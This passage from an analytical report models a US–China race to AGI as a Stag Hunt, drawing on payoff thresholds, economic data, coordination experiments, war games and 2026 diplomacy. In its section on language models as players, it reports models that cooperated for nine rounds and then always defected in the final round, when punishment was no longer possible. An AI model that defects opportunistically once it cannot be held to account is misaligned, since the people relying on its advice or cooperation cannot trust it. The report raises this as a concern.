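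Katzke and Futerman argue that verification of an ASI agreement "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They reason that a state should defect only when its confidence in its rival falls below a critical level. This level is always short of certainty, and it falls as the payoff gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. The same calculation, applied to four models, shows that how much trust a government needs depends on the payoffs.

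| Model | Assumptions | P − S | R − T | Threshold k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Running example | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | q = 15%, D = 9W | 0.85 | 0.50 | 63% |
| The same | q = 20%, D = 9W | 0.80 | 1.00 | 44% |
| The same | q = 20%, D = 9W, losing three times as bad | 1.60 | 1.00 | 62% |
| Roussel and colleagues | Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 79% |
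| The same | C = 5 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Katzke and Futerman | Payoff table in its intended order | 1 | 8 | 11% |

In the LessWrong model, k equals (1 − q)W / qD, the expected gain from winning divided by the expected loss from catastrophe, which has the same form as g/c. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, joint restraint becomes risk-dominant once the chance of losing control (q) passes about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, the game is already a Stag Hunt, but a government with no idea what its rival will do should still race. At 20%, making it three times as bad to lose the race raises the threshold k from 44% to 62%.

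Katzke and Futerman's 11% threshold comes from payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0. They score restraint alone at 0 and joint racing at 1, which implies that a state overtaken by its rival is hardly worse off than one still racing. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If restraint alone were worth −10, the threshold would be 58%. In their own example of an American decision to build ASI, the threshold is 90%.

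A wider gap between the two equilibria does not always help either. Suppose that in the running example the payoff from joint racing falls from 50 to 20, perhaps because it might lead to war, and the payoff from restraint alone falls from 38 to −20, because the winner would use its power harshly. The gap between joint restraint and joint racing grows from 20 to 50, yet the threshold k rises from 60% to 83%. Making a race more frightening lowers k only if it lowers the payoff from racing alone or harms a state that joins the race more than one that stays out.

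### Adding the returns that arrive before AGI

The analysis so far has counted only the payoffs from AGI. The repeated RAND model also counts interim returns from ordinary AI. In each round, AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the states collect these returns and continue to the next round. With probability 1 − p, AGI appears, the states receive the payoffs in the first table, and the game ends.

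In the simplest case, each state picks one pace and keeps it until the end. (RAND's other case, in which states punish a defection, belongs with the question of how to keep an agreement stable.) The long-run payoff for each outcome is then

payoff from AGI + p / (1 − p) × return per round.

The multiplier p / (1 − p) is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI. It is nine when p is 0.9 and one when p is 0.5.

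Suppose each state earns 5 per round if both restrain and 4 if both race, perhaps because a race wastes money on duplicated projects. A state that restrains alone earns 3 because its rival takes customers and talent. Only the lone racer's earnings remain to be specified.

| p | Lone racer's return | R | T | P | S | Threshold k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interim returns | – | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 | 60% |
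| 0.5 | 5.5 | 75 | 67.5 | 54 | 41 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 75 | 69 | 54 | 41 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 115 | 111.5 | 86 | 65 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 115 | 125 | 86 | 65 | None (Prisoner's Dilemma) |

If a round is a year, p = 0.5 means that AGI arrives in two years on average, and p = 0.9 means ten. A lone racer's return of 7 makes little difference over two years, but over ten it turns the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which no amount of trust can secure restraint. Near-term gains matter more when AGI is distant because a state collects them repeatedly, while it receives the AGI payoff and bears the harm from the danger only once.

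Two effects raise the threshold. One is temptation, the extra 0.5 that a lone racer earns over joint restraint. The other is the loss from being left behind, since a lone restrainer earns 3 instead of the 4 it would earn in a race. The second effect alone is substantial. If the lone racer earned 5, so that racing alone brought no extra near-term income, k would still be 72% with p at 0.9.

Abraham and colleagues list a high p, meaning a long wait, among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but this holds only if joint restraint yields more per round than racing alone. In that case, a long wait can even make joint restraint the better choice in a game that was originally a Prisoner's Dilemma. The original game is one when c is 10, but if racing alone yields 4.5 per round and p is 0.9, joint restraint is worth 115 and racing alone 112.5. If racing alone yields more per round than joint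 restraint, a long wait makes cooperation harder. When racing alone yields 5.5 per round, the running example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma once p exceeds about 94%.

Rival states may not cooperate even if joint restraint would bring more growth than joint racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

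A government that values next year's gains less than this year's faces the same thresholds, because AGI and the interim returns both lie in the future and all four long-run payoffs therefore shrink in the same proportion. But a leader who expects to leave office before AGI arrives may count only the interim returns. In the example, these form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 5.5 for racing alone, 5 for mutual restraint, 4 for mutual racing and 3 for restraint alone.

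The model also keeps p the same whether or not anyone races, although states race to reach AGI sooner. If any racing lowered p from 0.9 to 0.8, the average number of rounds of income would fall from nine to four, and with a lone racer's return of 5.5, the threshold would fall from 86% to 34%. But this result assumes that waiting for AGI has no downside. A government that urgently wanted AGI's benefits would not see nine years of ordinary income as compensation for the delay.

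### What the near-term gains are worth in practice

With p at 0.9, the running example becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when a lone racer earns about 0.9 more per round than it would under joint restraint, which is less than 1% of the value of being first to AGI. Economists have no measurements that precise. They also mostly measure AI's total effect on the economy, but the model requires the difference between racing and restraint.

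The economic gains from AI investment look large. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment rose 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But much of that equipment is imported, and GDP excludes imports. Some economists had credited AI with 39% or even 92% of American growth in 2025, before Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Computing equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and American companies such as Nvidia make many of their products in Asia.

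Other estimates fall between these. The research firm Capital Economics calculates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), combines software, data centres, power facilities and computers and subtracts net imports. It finds a meaningful contribution from 2025 to early 2026, though the size varies a good deal from quarter to quarter.

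All these figures measure spending, which is closer to the cost of racing than to its reward. Evidence of the rewards is harder to find. Soto and colleagues compared labour productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the highly exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly consistent over time, so the gains that experiments find for individual tasks do not yet show up in the whole economy. They add that earlier general-purpose technologies also took years to raise productivity. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify their spending if it continues, which he thought very unlikely. If he is right, a state that races may for some years earn less than one that restrains, which would favour cooperation if AGI is distant.

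Forecasts of the eventual gains vary by a factor of ten or more. The Canadian bank BMO compares two of them. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, while Anthropic's researchers first estimated a gain of 1.8 points a year in labour productivity growth and later lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2. The forecasts use different measures of productivity, and BMO points out that Anthropic, which sells AI, has an interest in optimism. More important for the model, Anthropic's original estimate concerned AI that already existed. A state could keep spreading such systems through its economy while it restrained work on AGI, so it would get most of this gain whether it restrained or raced.

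A RAND growth model is closer to the comparison a government needs. It contrasts a "Tool World" of specialised systems that assist people with an "Agent World" of systems that can act and replicate themselves, and it suggests that adopting agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Repeated every year, that difference would outweigh most reasons for restraint. But the Agent World represents the emergence of AGI itself, so in the model of Abraham and colleagues this growth should be counted mainly in A and B. Counting it among the interim returns as well would exaggerate the temptation to race.

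According to CBS News, Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending from its current level would take around 0.1% off GDP growth. A fall in share prices may be the larger danger, because their steep rise during the AI boom has encouraged wealthier Americans to spend more. A government that slowed AI development would bear these costs even if its rival slowed down too, so they lower the payoff from joint restraint as well as from restraint alone.

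On balance, the measured sacrifice looks modest for now, but even a modest sacrifice can matter if it lasts ten years. Governments may act on a higher estimate than economists would. The Spokesman-Review reports that President Trump and his advisers took the early growth estimates as evidence that regulation must not hinder AI. China's gains may depend less on racing if Abraham and colleagues are right that China puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States puts more on building frontier models.

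### When falling behind becomes permanent

The other large unknown is A − B, how much better it is to be first than second. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows until the follower cannot catch up. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. Each gap can widen the others, because better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the resulting income pays for more hardware.

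Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, because nobody knows how strong these effects are. Two patterns emerged. In one, the follower copies and invests, and the lead shrinks. In the other, even a modest lead compounds into dominance, sometimes leaving the leader with a hundred times the follower's income. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, can cause the second pattern, but so can the slower cycle of use, income and investment. A follower can often interrupt the slower cycle if it acts while the gap is small.

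The simulations show that both patterns are possible and that much depends on which one holds, but they don't show how likely either is. In the running example, if the second state can adopt AGI quickly enough to gain 80, racing for first place is worth only 4, and k falls from 60% to 20%. If it gains only 10, k is 90%. If it gains nothing, which is roughly what Tan assumes for the loser, k is 100% and the game is on the edge of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage therefore support cooperation even among governments that care little about catastrophe.

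With the slower cycle, the rival's interim returns could also affect who wins the race. In the RAND model, a lone restrainer has a 30% chance of being first in every round, however long its rival has been racing. That chance would fall if the rival reinvested its income in chips and data centres. If it fell to 20%, the threshold in the running example would be 90%, even without counting the interim returns. Sytsma's model assumes that AGI works reliably and does not escape control, so a government can use it to help estimate A − B but not c.

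### Testing the model's other assumptions

RAND assumes that exactly one state develops AGI, while the other adopts it and still benefits. This leaves out the possibility that the latecomer might do better than the pioneer by avoiding the pioneer's mistakes and expenses. If B were 120 and A 100, restraint alone would be worth 94 and joint racing 90, so a state would choose restraint whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues mention this second-mover advantage as a possible extension.

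Governments worry more about the opposite possibility, that the winner will subjugate the loser, but the model cannot represent this because B must be positive. If coming second were worth −50, the gain from racing would be 30, more than the shared cost of 20, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The fear of losing does not have this effect in the LessWrong model, because joint restraint there is a ban, which leaves no race to lose. A government that cannot tolerate second place may therefore find a ban easier to accept than an agreement to build carefully.

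The model also subtracts the shared cost c from both states' payoffs if either accelerates, even when the careful state finishes first. It seems more natural to assume that a reckless project does damage only if it succeeds. In the running example, that change raises the lone racer's payoff from 62 to 68 and the lone restrainer's from 38 to 44. Racing alone then yields only 2 less than joint restraint, and k rises to 75%.

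On the other hand, two racers may be more dangerous than one, since each leaves the other less time for safety. If the danger lowers each state's payoff by 20 with one racer and by 30 with two, joint racing is worth only 40, and k drops to 20%. Once the loss with two racers exceeds 32, a state should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race. A government might therefore have good reason to stay out of a race it could not prevent, but only if its own entry would add that much to the danger.

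States may also expect to suffer different shares of the harm. A state that expected to suffer only half the harm, 10 instead of 20, would prefer racing alone to joint restraint, so it would race whether or not it trusted its rival.

Under this assumption, unequal odds of winning can unexpectedly lower both states' thresholds. In the lopsided race described by Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning if both states show restraint, and the laggard can raise its own chance from 5% to 18% by racing alone. With the payoffs of the running example, the thresholds fall to about 31% for the frontrunner and 15% for the laggard. Neither state gains much by racing because neither can change the result much, yet both bear the full cost of 20 if either races.

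If the harm arises only when a racing state wins, the laggard's choice reverses. Racing brings it a gain of about 8 against an expected harm of less than 4, so it races even if it trusts the frontrunner completely. The frontrunner still does better to hold back, with about 85 against 77 for joining the race, because its project is the most likely to succeed and therefore the most likely to cause the harm.

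## Predicting what players do from experiments and policy exercises

In the running example, a government should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. Economists have run Stag Hunts with real money since about 1990, so there is evidence on how often people choose the stag when they know the exact payoffs. The share who do ranges from none to all, and much of the research is about why it varies.

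### Large groups and fixed pairs

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked students at Texas A&M University to choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell by ten cents for each unit of their own effort. Each earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10, like a hunter who waits for the stag after another has left.

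In groups of 14 to 16 students, efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). The students understood the game, because when the researchers removed the cost of effort, 84% chose the highest effort, 7, immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round.

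Pairs behaved differently under the same payoffs. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the researchers changed the pairs every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Students in larger groups need more confidence in each of the others, which helps to explain the collapse. If the only choices were 7 and 1, a student in a pair would need to be 50% sure that the other would choose 7 before choosing it too. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the 14 others would have to be about 95% likely to choose 7 for there to be a 50% chance that they all did.

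The United States and China are more like a fixed pair than a large group, which is encouraging. But if a country's restraint requires several rival companies to hold back, its government is making a promise on behalf of a group.

### Which payoffs bring people to the stag

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 participants played two-person Stag Hunts with changing partners and no communication. It compared the games by how likely the other player can be to choose hare before stag stops being the best choice. This maximum probability, which the paper calls the size of stag's basin of attraction, is 1 − k, or 40% in the running example.

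On average, people chose stag more often when they needed less confidence in the other player. But the threshold left much of the variation unexplained. Among games with k between 50% and 90%, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which students at Brown University played 16 Stag Hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player always earned 90 if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare, while the other two payoffs varied. The table shows three of these games and the running example, rescaled so that its R and P are also 90 and 60.

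| Game | T | S | Threshold k | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in threshold | 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| Closest in payoffs | 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Next closest in payoffs | 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| Running example, rescaled | 78 | 42 | 60% | – | – |

A government that used the experiment with the closest threshold to its own would expect its rival to show restraint about 20% of the time once both had some experience. If it used the one with the closest payoffs, it would expect between 50% and 84%. The first game has almost the same threshold as the running example, but its hare hunter gets 60 or 65 and so hardly needs to think about the other player. In the running example, the racing state's payoff also depends on its rival, so racing is less safe.

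Other experiments suggest that this matters. In 2001 Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three games that all had a threshold of 80%. They varied how much a player gained by choosing the better response to the other's behaviour, and found that students turned to hare more often when that gain was larger. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* questions whether the larger gain was the cause. In the 2001 games with a larger gain, the hare payoff also varied less relative to the stag payoff. When this relative riskiness was held constant, a larger gain made no difference to what people chose, but they chose hare much more often when it was made relatively safer.

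When Dal Bó and colleagues had students play the first game in the table by itself, instead of alongside 15 others, more chose stag from the start and the share rose to a high level. One explanation they consider is that people find it harder to reason about another player's doubts when they have many decisions to make. Governments negotiate over trade, Taiwan and much else while they decide about AGI, so the version with all 16 games may be the better comparison.

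Even a good average would be a weak guide to what a particular pair of states will do. In one of the 16 games, where stag was risk-dominant with a threshold of 43%, one session ended with more than 90% of students choosing stag and another with less than 20%.

### Can promises help?

The students in these experiments could not talk to each other. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let players announce what they intended to do, without holding them to it. In their Stag Hunt, a player who chose hare earned 800 whatever the other player did. Players earned 1,000 each if both chose stag, and a player who chose stag alone earned nothing. In the second half of the experiment, both players chose stag 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message, and 90% when both could.

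The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises may carry no information, and the running example shows why. A state that restrains itself gets 70 if its rival does too and 38 if the rival races. A state that races gets 62 if its rival restrains itself and 50 if the rival also races. Whatever a state plans to do, it does better if its rival restrains itself, so it would promise restraint either way, and the promise does not reveal its plan.

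Aumann's objection applies whenever T is higher than P, as it is in all the AGI models compared above. It does not apply to the game of Cooper and colleagues, because a player who plans to choose hare gets 800 whatever the other player does and so has no reason to lie. Aumann's argument convinced Harsanyi, who cited it when he gave up payoff dominance.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would still help. If a state promises restraint and expects its rival to believe it, the state gets 70 by keeping the promise and 62 by breaking it, so it has a reason to keep it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that expects to be believed does better by cheating.

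*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested the question on students in Barcelona. In each round, one member of each pair sent the other a written message saying which choice they intended to make, and then both chose. The three Stag Hunts all had T above P, with thresholds of 67%, 86% and 88%. Senders promised stag 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. Both players chose stag in 86% of rounds, compared with 16% in sessions without messages. With messages, the size of the threshold made little difference.

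Charness also reversed the order, so that senders committed to a choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this. The rate at which both players chose stag fell to 38%. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two quickly settled on hare, and two were still divided after ten rounds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, senders usually promised to cooperate, but only about one promise in ten was true.

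In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton report a much less hopeful result from Manchester. Students played two games, the one Cooper and colleagues had used and one in which Aumann's objection applies. They played both in much the same way when they could not send messages. When both players could send messages by computer, they made similar promises in the two games but kept them far less often in the second.

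| Experiment | Does Aumann's objection apply? | Joint stag without messages | Joint stag with messages | Promises of stag kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | 2% | 70% | 87% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Charness, message before choice | Yes | 16% | 86% | 94% |
| Charness, choice before message | Yes | 13% | 38% | 57% |

A government can compare the last column with its own threshold, which is 60% in the running example. At that threshold, it should act on a promise as reliable as those in Charness's main experiment, but not on one only as reliable as those in the second Manchester game. A promise made after the sender had already chosen would fall just short of 60%.

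In the second game of the Manchester experiment, messages also raised the share of rounds in which one player chose stag and the other hare, from 27% to 47%. They persuaded more players to risk choosing stag without making their partners much more likely to do the same, so more players received S, the payoff for choosing stag alone.

The reason for the difference between the two cities is unclear. When Charness gave Barcelona students the payoffs of the second Manchester game, they reached joint stag 84% of the time, so the payoffs cannot be the reason. Charness suggests that promises from both sides may be harder to interpret than a promise from one, that people may take handwriting more seriously than a computer message, or that students in the two places may have expected different things of each other.

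The finding about whether players choose before or after sending a message is probably the more important one for diplomacy. A government that offers restraint while its laboratories are already working at full speed resembles a player who chose before sending the message. Its rival has reason to ask whether the government will change the programme or is only describing it favourably.

### From students to governments

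Students in these experiments typically earned between $10 and $40, and a student who hunted the stag alone could try again a few minutes later, whereas a state that restrains itself alone might never recover. Dal Bó and colleagues found that behaviour did not depend on the students' attitudes to risk, but they tested this with a maximum prize of $35. A state, like Jervis's starving hunter, has more to lose than these students and so has more reason for caution.

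A race to AGI may happen only once, so the first round of an experiment may be a better guide than the last. That makes the evidence somewhat more favourable to cooperation, since people often start out hopeful and learn to distrust each other. In Charness's sessions without messages, 55–60% chose stag in the first two rounds and 35–40% in the last two.

Students in experiments differ from governments most in what they know. The experimenter gives them the payoffs, and each student can see that the other has the same ones. Governments have to estimate their own payoffs and guess at their rival's, and they may not agree that they are in a Stag Hunt. Students also decide for themselves, while a government's choice results from arguments between ministries, companies and military services.

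However, states know who they are dealing with and expect to meet again, which helped the fixed pairs in Texas. The experiments are therefore more useful for judging what would make restraint more or less likely than for estimating how likely it is. Lowering the threshold and making racing look less safe both usually make restraint more likely. How much a promise helps depends on when and how the sender makes it.

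### Simulated races to AGI

War games have a more realistic setting than experiments, but researchers don't control the payoffs. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had noticed.

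Races were common. Companies generally sided with their own governments. They tended to stress safety to those governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most frequent events. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, which is the danger that Katzke and Futerman infer from their premises.

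Players did reach agreements to slow down and focus on safety, usually after governments had taken control of their companies or formed partnerships with them. Even then, trust was difficult and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In the RAND model, such a guarantee raises B, the value of coming second, so a state can be less confident of its rival's restraint and still find it worthwhile to hold back.

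The study does not count how often the teams cooperated, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability of cooperation. Its evidence is the recollections of three people who ran the games. The game is designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it may produce more crises than the real world would. The games also ended in mid-2024, well before the recent advances in AI.

In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, participants instead advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the group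 recommended a response.

The participants disagreed much as the models would predict. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

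These two judgements correspond to c (the shared harm from risky AGI) and A − B (the advantage of being first). Participants given the same scenario assumed different payoffs and so played different games. A laboratory experiment cannot show this, because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

The exercise is weaker evidence of whether two states would end up restraining themselves. The scenario fixed China's choice to race in advance, so participants were choosing how to respond to a racing rival, and some still wanted an understanding with it. Recommending restraint in a one-day exercise also has no consequences for the person who does it. An official who favours restraint there might not defend it in office, with elections approaching and companies lobbying against it.

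### Language models as players and advisers

Researchers can now run thousands of games between language models, far more than they could with officials. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two Stag Hunts. The models' scores on the coordination games were fairly similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, compared with about 37% for human players.

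Cooperation rates also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases of OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Some models that cooperated for nine rounds always defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish them. This is worrying if such models are used for advice on AGI, because the arrival of AGI could be the last round. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the changes between versions make the old scores a poor guide to how the new models would play.

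A model's country of origin is not a reliable guide to its behaviour either. *Not a Monolith* (2026) had models from Chinese laboratories write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the laboratories differed too much from one another to be treated as a bloc. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played states in a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, but the Chinese models as a group behaved differently from the Western ones, especially when playing the United States.

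Experiments with communication between models need to be interpreted with the same care as those with students. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a Stag Hunt in which four models each broadcast one word before choosing. If all four choose stag, each gets 10, while a model that chooses hare gets 3 whatever the others do. As in the game of Cooper and colleagues, Aumann's objection does not apply here, so cooperation among the models would not show that promises work between states that gain from deceiving each other.

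A government that asks a language model to play its rival may thus learn more about the model and its instructions than about the rival. If officials on both sides start to rely on models for advice, however, each government will also have to predict the advice the other gets from its models, and a new model version could change that advice even if the other government's policy stays the same.

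## Reading intentions in Washington and Beijing

To judge whether its rival is at least 60% likely to show restraint, the threshold in the running example, a government has to work out which of the rival's words and actions would be different if the rival planned to exploit it.

### When a signal carries information

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the standard account in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state prefers joint cooperation to exploiting the other side, so its payoffs form a Stag Hunt. An untrustworthy state would rather exploit, so its payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate how likely the other is to be trustworthy. A gesture should raise that estimate only if an untrustworthy state would be less likely than a trustworthy one to make it.

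The running example shows how much a state must give up to make a convincing gesture. Suppose Washington wants joint restraint, and Beijing knows this, but Washington distrusts Beijing enough to race. If Beijing is trustworthy, it has the usual payoffs, with a shared harm c of 20. If it is untrustworthy, it expects a harm of only 10, which gives it 72 for racing alone, 70 for joint restraint and 60 for joint racing.

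Now suppose that Beijing could persuade Washington to hold back by making a gesture that lowers its own payoff. A trustworthy Beijing would move from joint racing (50) to joint restraint (70), so it would accept a loss of up to 20 to make the gesture. An untrustworthy Beijing would move from joint racing (60) to racing alone (72), so it would accept a loss of at most 12. A loss of 15 therefore proves that Beijing is trustworthy, but a loss of 5 does not, because either type would accept it.

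In RAND's notation, the sacrifice a gesture requires must be between g, the gain from racing, and c, the harm that a trustworthy state expects. There is room between them whenever c is greater than g, which is also the condition for a Stag Hunt. A state that prefers cooperation can therefore prove it without giving up too much, provided that a suitable gesture exists and the rival can see it.

The burden can also differ between the two types. Opening a laboratory to foreign inspectors is easy for a state with nothing to hide but disastrous for one with a secret crash programme.

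Kydd's main example of success is the end of the Cold War. Soviet leaders had talked about peaceful coexistence for decades. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who meant to threaten Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions, so Western governments had reason to revise their opinion of Soviet intentions.

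However, even a trustworthy rival may race if it does not trust the government trying to read its intentions. Suppose Washington is 80% sure that Beijing wants the stag and thinks that, if so, Beijing is 75% likely to trust Washington enough to restrain itself. Washington's estimate of the chance of Chinese restraint is then 80% × 75%, or 60%, which only just reaches the threshold.

### How talks could stop fear from spreading

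A state gives up almost nothing by making ordinary diplomatic promises, and Aumann's objection is that it would make them whatever it planned to do. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found conditions under which talks can still prevent an arms race.

In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and neither knows how inclined the other is to do so. Almost all types of player would prefer that neither side arm, but a few would arm whatever the other side did. Under some conditions, the small chance of facing one of these few is enough to make an arms race certain.

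To see how, imagine 100 governments that might be in power in the rival capital, each as unsure about its opponent as its opponent is about it. Five would race regardless. Ten need more than 95% confidence in the other side before they restrain themselves, 20 need more than 85%, 30 need more than 65%, and the last 35 need more than 35%. Because five always race, nobody can be more than 95% confident, so the next ten race too. That caps confidence at 85%, so the next 20 race. The cap then falls to 65%, so the next 30 race, and finally to 35%, so the last 35 do too. All 100 end up racing, although 95 of them preferred mutual restraint.

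Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments talk before choosing. If the share of governments that would arm regardless of their rival's choice is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. Aumann's objection does not rule this out, because governments want different things from talks. One that has already decided to race or to restrain wants only to make its rival hold back. A wavering government also wants to learn what its rival will do so that it can do the same, and may therefore send a different message. Once the wavering governments have identified themselves, fear no longer spreads through them to everyone else.

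The result has two limits. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody believes what is said and talks change nothing. Talks also cannot secure cooperation if a large share of governments would race regardless. In the running example, if Washington thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Beijing sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, no conversation that leaves this estimate unchanged can raise its confidence in Beijing's cooperation to 60%. Two governments that put the risk of losing control at 5% might both be in that position.

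### What each government says it wants

Official American policy, set by an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for all AI, not only for systems that far exceed human thinking.) Trump was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that laboratories at the frontier were its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

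*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the same administration announced plans for an incident line that the two countries could use to warn each other about AI accidents. Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies, and there need not be one, because a government that intends to race at full speed still does not want a runaway program to start a war.

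Xi talks more about control than about winning. At the White House in September, he said the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control", as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relayed the official Chinese account.

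China's policy documents put most weight on using AI widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for the use of AI-equipped devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The guidelines cover industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. But a 2017 State Council plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which would be hard to achieve while trailing another country.

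Neither position includes an offer to slow down if the other side does. Support for "human control" is not such an offer, since a state that is racing also wants to control what it builds. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

Each government has also suspected that calls for restraint serve the other. When Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower development that September, Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

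### The September agreement and what followed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel ended with the change of president in Washington. The two governments agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

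At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews quotes the relevant passages.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
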